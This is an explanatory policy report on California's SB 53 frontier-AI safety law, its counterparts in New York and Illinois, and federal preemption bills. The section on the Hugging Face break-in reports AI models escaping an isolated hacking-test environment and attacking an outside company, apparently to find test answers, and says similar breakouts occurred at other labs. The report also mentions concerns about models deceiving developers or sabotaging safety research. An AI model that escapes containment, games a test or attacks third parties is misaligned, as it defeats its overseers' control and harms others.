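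Two trade associations, NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, asked Hochul to veto the bill. The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, ran advertisements saying it would hurt start-ups. Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the bill, said he had shown early drafts to the companies it would affect. He complained that Californian venture capital groups had declined to suggest changes and then spent money to kill the bill. Some start-ups and investors supported it, as some had supported SB 53.

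New York Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendment became law the following March. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *The new frontier* that it brought New York "neatly into alignment with California". The amended law uses California's $500 million revenue threshold. An early version of the bill also required outside evaluations, but this requirement met fierce opposition and was not in the signed text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS.

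SB 53 probably made New York's AI law milder, because it gave Governor Hochul a finished and less demanding text to copy. Critics had warned that SB 53 would encourage other states to regulate, but New York was already doing so.

### Illinois added audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Its audit requirement starts a year later and has no equivalent in California or New York (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

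Each year, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with the law's framework requirements. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. California's legislators had removed a similar requirement from SB 53 a few weeks before passing it.

TechNet, which had asked for changes to SB 53, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. But as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explained, the audits check only whether a company meets its own standards, not whether its models are safe. An auditor can easily tell whether a company ran a test it had promised to run, but it is harder to judge whether the company took "appropriate" precautions as promised, so TechNet's objection applies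 mainly to vague frameworks.

Scott Wisor, policy director at Secure AI, helped shape the bill and saw the opposite problem, that a company could follow its framework exactly, pass the audit and still release something dangerous. As a next step, he wanted outside evaluators to judge the risk itself.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. This was a modest change for Anthropic, which had worried about the audits in SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53 only after legislators had removed audits from that bill.

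OpenAI had moved further. In August 2025 it had asked California to excuse companies that signed other agreements. In April 2026 Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, told an Illinois Senate committee that the federal government was still well placed to lead on frontier safety, but that she also wanted Illinois, California and New York to advance "aligned frameworks" that could help create "a de facto national direction of travel". No other company that resisted SB 53 is known to have come closer to proposing it as a national standard, though OpenAI was endorsing a common approach rather than California's law alone.

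Both companies also had a commercial reason to support the Illinois bill. They already had to comply with SB 53, so a similar law would cost them little and make a very different one less likely. The audits could give them a slight advantage over smaller rivals, though that doesn't show it was their motive.

### What a developer must do three times

The three laws share their main definitions, including the computing threshold and the meaning of catastrophic risk. The table shows some of the differences for a large frontier developer. It is based mainly on *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), a comparison by the accounting firm KPMG.

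| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
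| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Special whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |

A developer that discovers a critical safety incident at 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, with nobody in imminent danger, must report it to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday but has until 21 March to tell California. It will probably write one report by Thursday and send it to all three states. For companies covered by all three laws, the practical deadline is now three days, though the trade associations had complained that California's 15 days might be too short.

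All three states also require a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, so the developer sends 12 a year instead of four, although the same text may satisfy each state. The three attorneys general can each sue over the same failure. If the developer leaves a required document off its website, the maximum combined penalty is $3 million for a first violation and $7 million for a repeat violation.

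Illinois may have added another requirement. KPMG describes a rule barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement on file with the state. This is closer to registration than anything in SB 53, though filing a statement is much easier than waiting for approval.

### Is that a patchwork?

Lawyers described the result in opposite ways. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois had added to an "emerging patchwork". Two days after the signing, Crowell & Moring wrote in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) that the three states had created "essentially a national framework".

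So far, the three states' laws are similar enough that a developer can write one framework for all of them and follow the strictest rule on each point. That costs more than obeying California's law alone, but much less than obeying three unrelated laws. This could change, since CSIS found similar bills pending in Michigan and Massachusetts, and Michigan's would also require audits.

For start-ups, the three laws have barely produced the patchwork that Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz feared, because all three impose their heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

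The argument is much stronger against the rest of state AI law. McCune discussed it in spring 2026 with Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, in *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*. Perault counted roughly 1,500 state AI bills that year and thought about 200 had become law the year before. One early draft in Tennessee would have made using AI for work that needs a licence, such as medicine, a felony of the same class as murder. He said one of the firm's start-ups hadn't been following a bill that would have put it out of business until the firm warned it.

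That is a real problem for a small company, but SB 53 did not cause it and repealing SB 53 would not solve it.

Thierer's complaint that a few states make policy for everyone else also applies when those states' laws converge. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states have about 20 percent of the US population but about 40 percent of the AI market. Perault suspected that Democrats who were happy for California and New York to set national rules would be less happy if Texas and Florida did.

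### Attempts to block state laws

Congress first tried to block state AI laws in the summer of 2025, with a ten-year moratorium attached to a budget bill. The Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1. In 2026, McCune still thought the moratorium had been "the right thing to do" and that people had misunderstood it. Perault pointed out that it exempted laws of general application, so a state could still have punished fraud committed with AI under an ordinary fraud law. That exemption would not have protected SB 53, which applies only to AI developers.

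Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating similar preemption language again by November 2025. They tried to put it in the annual defence bill and failed. Around the same time, the White House drafted an executive order that called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law", according to The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. Senator Wiener told the magazine that a president cannot nullify state law by executive order.

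On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The order could not repeal SB 53, so developers still had to obey it, but California risked losing a lawsuit or federal money.

On 20 March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a national law that would override state AI laws imposing "undue burdens" and set a minimally burdensome national standard, as Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reported. Ball and Chilson would probably have disagreed about whether SB 53 was an undue burden.

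The administration's attitude to frontier AI began to change in April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, officials then considered reviewing the most capable models before release, but compliance with the order they issued in June was voluntary.

### Bills that copy SB 53 and override it

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. Its main provision would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could displace the frontier laws of all three states.

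According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, the draft's transparency and audit rules would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. The bargain resembled Ball's 2025 proposal, which offered federal disclosure rules in return for a three-year pause on certain state laws. The draft would have made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation permanent and given it more than $300 million over three years. Thierer had wanted that centre, rather than the states, to handle frontier models.

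Legal researcher Charlie Bullock thought the proposal was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far. But in *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged that it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state AI laws.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July. It repeats much of SB 53 almost word for word, including the 10^26 threshold, most of the definition of catastrophic risk and most of the topics a framework must address, but it also goes considerably further than SB 53.

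The federal bill classifies companies differently from SB 53. A "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A developer with $60 million in revenue and $1.2 billion in spending over that period would face the federal bill's heavier duties but not California's. The reverse would be true for a developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $400 million in AI spending over three years. Ball had also proposed a spending test, but the bill's test would not cover a company with no revenue, because a developer must meet both conditions.

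The bill also defines a critical safety incident more broadly. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Erin Houchin referred to a model that had escaped its developer's tests that week when she explained her support.

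### What would happen to SB 53?

Under the FRONTIER Act, no state may "adopt or enforce" a law imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. Those areas cover most of SB 53. California's whistleblower rules would probably survive, since none of the three clearly includes them. States could also keep laws that protect children or govern how people use AI.

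The word "new" makes the clause ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they predate the federal act. A developer would reply that the ban on enforcing state laws would achieve little if it spared existing ones. The sponsors said they wanted a uniform national standard, which supports the developer's reading, but a court might have to settle the question. Unlike the freeze in the June draft, this clause has no expiry date.

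State attorneys general could opt in to enforce the bill's rules on independent assessments, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would suspend any lawsuit they had brought.

### Is SB 53 strong enough to be the federal rule?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, called SB 53 inadequate as a federal standard. It said the law has no system for checking that companies keep their promises, no minimum standard for those promises, too little flexibility for a federal statute, and no emergency powers. ARI pointed out that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it identifies from a model already in use. It also quoted Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

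The third criticism would not matter much in California, where the legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can revise an outdated definition. Congress may need years to do the same. A weak state law could therefore become a much worse rule if Congress copied it and barred states from going further.

The FRONTIER Act addresses most of this list:

| ARI's criticism of SB 53 | What the FRONTIER Act would do |
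|---|---|
| Nobody checks compliance | Require yearly independent audits, and have licensed outside bodies assess the very largest developers |
| No minimum standard | Have a Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for frameworks |
| Too hard to update | Let that official revise those requirements and raise the coverage thresholds, but not lower them |
| No emergency powers | Let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |

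The third row has a serious weakness. If training becomes more efficient, as Reason Foundation expected, models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations may become as dangerous as those above that threshold. Only Congress could respond, because the official could not lower the threshold and the states could not impose their own disclosure duties.

ARI itself gave the bill a mixed review in ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

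Under the emergency power, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the Secretary made a new finding each time. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. In return, this procedure would be the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit would matter to Anthropic because on 12 June the government had used an export control directive to block foreign access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable.

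### Where the companies and analysts stood

Andreessen Horowitz wanted Congress to override state rules on AI development but not to adopt SB 53's approach. McCune said Democrats were asking for an SB 53-style safety framework in the federal package, and Perault said the firm would "strongly oppose" provisions of that kind. They argued that such rules favour companies with the most lawyers and would disadvantage start-ups.

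The reply is the same as in California, that a threshold can exempt start-ups from most of the compliance work. But the firm's position shows that it wanted more than uniform rules. If it had objected only to a patchwork of state laws, a single federal version of SB 53 would have resolved its objection.

OpenAI and Anthropic both preferred federal rules but supported state laws while Congress had passed none. Anthropic had called the 2025 moratorium "too blunt". Meta had welcomed SB 53 after the signing, yet Nathan Calvin of Encode told The New Republic that it was among the companies lobbying hardest to block state regulation. Calvin opposes preemption, so he is not a neutral source. The welcome and the lobbying could both be true, since a company can accept one mild law and still want to prevent many others.

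The free-market analysts had mostly stated their views on preemption in 2025. The FRONTIER Act would give Thierer and Ball a national standard, but it would include the kind of government-set requirements Ball had argued against. Chilson's objections to SB 53's vague terms would also apply to the federal bill, because it copies most of those terms.

### The political money

The American Innovators Network spent fairly small sums in New York. Transformer found that the group had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in 2025 and had spent over $100,000 on digital ads since the start of June. Almost $60,000 of that went to Google ads against the RAISE Act, and Google showed those ads more than six million times.

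The super PACs launched in August 2025 had far more money. Leading the Future started with $100 million, and Meta pledged tens of millions to its California committee and one other. That money was for elections in general, so these amounts don't show how much anyone spent fighting laws like SB 53.

Groups defending state AI laws had donors too. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, a news article from late 2025, cited a Forbes profile of a $150 million lobbying fight over those laws. It described ARI as a dominant group on the states' side, with money from donor networks concerned with AI safety and effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways to do good. ARI's funding is a reason to read its criticism of SB 53 as advocacy, but anyone can check its four points against the text of the law.

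### Congress after the midterms

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on 23 July. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on their own draft in September. The draft would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care is closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Companies that asked Congress to override state laws could therefore end up with a stricter law than California's.

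Neither bill is likely to become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) expected the patchwork of state laws to outlast the elections but thought the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. SB 53 remains in force until Congress passes such a standard.

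## Which predictions about SB 53 held up in its first year?

The prediction that held up best was that California would soon want to tighten SB 53. Reason Foundation's warning that the computing threshold would go out of date also came true within the year. Nobody outside the state government can yet check Ball's prediction of a flood of incident reports, but the best-known AI incident of 2026 fell outside the reporting rules. There is little evidence on what the law has cost companies or whether it has exposed their secrets.

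### Frameworks and the first complaint

Anthropic published its compliance framework before the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sorts its models by risk and sets safeguards for each level, led to the first public accusation under SB 53.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk, the first to reach that level. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework required safeguards meant to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not seem to have put those safeguards in place before the release.

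OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Based on tests and the judgment of internal experts, it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model.

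OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to do damage unnoticed. The timing of the clarification is harder to defend, because a framework does little to restrain a company that can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour on the day of a release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored the law, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, and no lawsuit over GPT-5.3-Codex is known. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* had warned that enforcement could stall because a single office, busy with consumer protection, antitrust and civil rights cases, has to bring every case. The lack of a known lawsuit is consistent with that warning, but the Attorney General may instead have found OpenAI's reading reasonable.

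Ball had expected audits to turn frameworks into box-ticking, but legislators removed the audits, so that prediction remains untested in California. This dispute gives some support to the related worry that companies would protect themselves with vague promises, but one disputed passage doesn't show that frameworks in general have become vaguer. Disclosure also did some good in this case, because OpenAI's published framework and safety report allowed the Midas Project to compare the company's promise with its conduct.

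Tyler Johnston, who founded the group, thought a violation would be especially embarrassing because SB 53 asks for so little.

### Did the law stop companies from cutting back?

Anthropic predicted that SB 53 would stop developers from withdrawing their safety disclosures. The evidence from 2026 is mostly about what developers promised in those disclosures, not whether they withdrew them.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses nine leading AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain danger points. SB 53 allows this if a company gives its reasons when it changes its framework. It probably doesn't require a company to give reasons if the promise was in a separate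 voluntary policy.

Anthropic had also said the law would keep developers from abandoning commitments "quietly". In November, critics including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares signed the "MisAnthropic Statement", which accused Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation" (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*). The lobbying charge resembles Sacks's, though some of the signatories want far stricter rules than he does. The statement is not an audit, but together with the institute's finding it suggests that Anthropic expected too much of a disclosure law.

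Moses complained that developers' risk reports consistently underestimate threats and omit important information, such as cases of models going rogue. If he is right, companies can keep publishing reports without telling the public everything it needs to know.

### Secrets and costs

The trade associations had feared that thieves might steal confidential risk summaries from the Office of Emergency Services, and that the paperwork would burden companies. The summaries are secret and companies don't have to report their compliance costs, so public records don't show whether either fear came true.

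The large costs OpenAI has described came from security work rather than disclosure. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that, according to OpenAI, strengthening security for models in training and evaluation had taken "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI did this work after its models had broken into another company, and SB 53 did not tell it which safeguards to build.

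### The Hugging Face break-in

Ball predicted that the August 2025 version of the bill would produce "a ton of mandatory reports", before legislators narrowed the definition of an incident. Nobody outside the state government can check this yet, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary isn't due until January 2027.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to an isolated environment. At least two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI concluded that they had been looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing.

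California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. The law's four kinds of incident show why.

| Kind of incident | How the break-in compares |
|---|---|
| Tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights | No known death or injury, which the law requires |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No known harm near the law's scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
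| Loss of control of a frontier model | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have died or been injured |
| Deception of the developer | Arguable, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it |

SB 53's exclusion for tests applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation was too simple. A lawyer could argue that models which slip out of a test environment have subverted their developer's controls, and that an unsupervised cyberattack is one of the ways the law says a model could cause a catastrophe. But escaping doesn't necessarily involve deception, and the state would still have had to show a material increase in catastrophic risk.

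Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, and Constantin says none of them triggered the law either. By November the governor's office was referring to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models had escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The number of incidents that companies have not disclosed is unknown.

The narrower definition therefore solved the problem Ball had identified but left officials relying on companies to volunteer the serious incidents.

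Other states turned to older laws. In August, 15 states led by Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird demanded an explanation from OpenAI. The *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the company might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. This gives some support to Thierer's view that general laws already cover AI. However, the attorneys general could write the letter only because the break-in had become public, so their laws did not provide the early warning that incident reporting is meant to give.

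In November 2026, Singer and colleagues concluded in their Carnegie Endowment report that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They noted that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed had since been documented. They still considered SB 53 "a critical first step", and thought its value would depend on the state's early choices, such as how detailed frameworks must be and how officials sort incident reports.

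After working on the Carnegie report, three contributors moved to organisations with a stake in the law. Cuéllar, an author, went to Anthropic. Ball, a member of the advisory group, went to OpenAI, and Michael Chen, another author, went to the Office of Emergency Services. The report concluded that the law is sound but needs strengthening. That is close to what both companies were saying by then, though Cuéllar's working group had favoured disclosure backed by verification since 2025.

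### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, which it defined as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

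A year earlier, OpenAI had asked to satisfy California's rules by signing other agreements. It now said it supported SB 53. With federal legislation stalled, it said it favoured "reverse federalism", in which states adopt the main safety standards first and Congress builds a national standard from them. 김 (2026), in *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?*, attributed the change to security worries after the hack.

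OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face break-in. It might not cover another OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, because posting there doesn't necessarily expose anyone's confidential information. It also might not cover a model that sabotages its own developer, because the definition concerns third parties.

The requested extension of SB 53 to models in training would also not close the main gap by itself. The law's incident rules already apply to a finished frontier model that the public cannot yet use. The Hugging Face incident escaped them mostly because nobody was hurt and the damage was too small. Unless legislators also changed those conditions, OpenAI could suffer the same break-in again and still have no duty to tell the state.

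Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, which sells AI control systems, thought OpenAI's proposal might create a "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had already paid for much of the monitoring it was proposing, while smaller rivals would have to hire staff and buy technology. OpenAI made a similar argument against state rules in 2025, telling Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that "early-stage teams often cannot". Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary, and his company could gain customers from them. The advantage to established developers would be small if legislators applied the new duties only to companies above the $500 million revenue threshold.

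Senator Wiener's view of his law seems to have changed over the summer. In July he told KQED that it was still strong but that the work was not finished. By September, according to Pho, he was saying Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill would have counted some dangerous events as incidents before anyone was hurt. But it also used the 10^26 threshold, so it might have missed some of the same models.

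Anthropic had its own change in mind. Since June it had been recommending a lower computing threshold for large developers.

OpenAI's proposed duty to monitor models would take away some of companies' freedom to choose their own safeguards, which was part of the reason free-market analysts such as Ball and Reason Foundation accepted SB 53 in 2025. Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute still favoured mandated transparency in October, two months after OpenAI's request. Chilson, who had thought the risks too small to justify even disclosure, would now have to account for unsupervised cyberattacks that had happened, although none had come close to the catastrophes the law describes.

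### Moves to tighten the law

Ball predicted that the law's sponsors would return with more bills, and that a later legislature could amend SB 53 so that the state would in effect write the companies' plans. Within 14 months of the signing, a report to Newsom recommended something close to that.

Newsom first signed two bills on auditing. SB 813 creates a voluntary system in which state-approved organisations can check AI models, and a company may cite such a check if it is later sued over harm. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, from 2029. As Moses pointed out, neither bill requires developers to be audited. On 18 September 2026 Newsom also ordered state agencies to carry out these laws faster and to recommend stronger ones.

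The Governor of California published the recommendations on 18 November in the announcement *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under them, the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline standards for all AI companies. Developers would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and would have to report more kinds of incidents. The state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

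Chilson predicted that legislators would narrow or remove the exemption for small developers once they had the votes. The call for standards covering "all" companies is some evidence for that prediction, though a bill could still set lighter duties for small ones.

Ball and Chilson were right that more rules would follow, but the legislature's appetite for them was only part of the reason. The governor's office cited the escapes from test environments and the prospect of AI that improves itself. The pressure came from incidents that no one was required to report, whereas Reason Foundation had feared that legislators would turn to heavier regulation if the filings became routine.

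None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will start working with the legislature then to carry out the recommendations. California laws usually take effect in the January after they pass, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028. A bill generally needs a two-thirds vote to take effect sooner.

### The computing threshold in practice

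On 4 December 2026, Anthropic revealed that SB 53 covers fewer of its models than outsiders had assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer operations to train than the law's threshold of 10^26. Many used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post added that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later training in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. SB 53 also counts the computing used in that stage.

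Outside estimates of training compute had been unreliable from the start. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment reported that analysts thought a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, had passed 10^26 operations. In January 2026 Stanford Law School wrote that no current model had done so.

Under SB 53 as enacted, a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer, but most of the company's duties apply only to its models above that threshold.

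| Duty | Model above 10^26 | The same company's model below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the model in the framework | Yes | No |
| Publish a transparency report at release | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Encouraged, not required |
| Protect safety staff who report a catastrophic danger | Yes | Yes |

The last row differs because the whistleblower rules refer to "foundation models", the law's broader term for general-purpose models, which has no minimum amount of computing. Even that protection doesn't apply if a company has never trained or begun to train a model above the threshold.

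A model can become a frontier model after its release. If a developer trains one with 7 × 10^25 operations and later adds two rounds of reinforcement learning at 2 × 10^25 each, the total rises to 9 × 10^25 and then 11 × 10^25, so the second round puts the model over the threshold. The law is less clear about a developer that uses a large model's outputs to train a new, smaller one. It counts work on "a preceding foundation model", but doesn't clearly add the large model's computing to the small one's total.

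Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer. Kaplan wrote about most, but not all, of the year's models, and a commenter on backslashN's post guessed that the company's largest, Mythos and Fable, were above the threshold. But the disclosure affects how to judge Anthropic's support for SB 53, because the law applied to far fewer of the company's products than its endorsement suggested, and the public learned this only 11 months after the law took effect.

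However, Anthropic is asking for a change that would burden it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said the company had described 10^26 FLOPs as a starting point when it backed SB 53 and has recommended 10^25 since June, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He thought the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believed it trained its models more efficiently, which would also mean that the current threshold favours Anthropic.

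McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10^26 threshold for leaving the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The threshold can be only part of the explanation, because the law's conditions about injury and damage would still have applied even if all the models involved had exceeded it. OpenAI keeps its computing figures secret, so outsiders can't confirm whether they did.

Reason Foundation had estimated that training efficiency doubles about every 16 months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train when Newsom signed the law would have taken a little over 5 × 10^25 by the time of Kaplan's post. The figure would drop below 10^25 in early 2030, so Anthropic's proposal would delay the problem by a few years, or fewer if efficiency improves faster. Legislators could instead measure spending. Reason Foundation described a Michigan bill with no computing threshold, which would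 cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model.

California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the threshold by 1 January 2027. The law directs it to prefer definitions that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. A computing threshold meets the first criterion fairly well but fails the second, because laboratories usually keep their computing figures secret and SB 53 does not require them in transparency reports. The state could require them, but McCandlish acknowledged that even Anthropic's voluntary disclosure hurt the company competitively.
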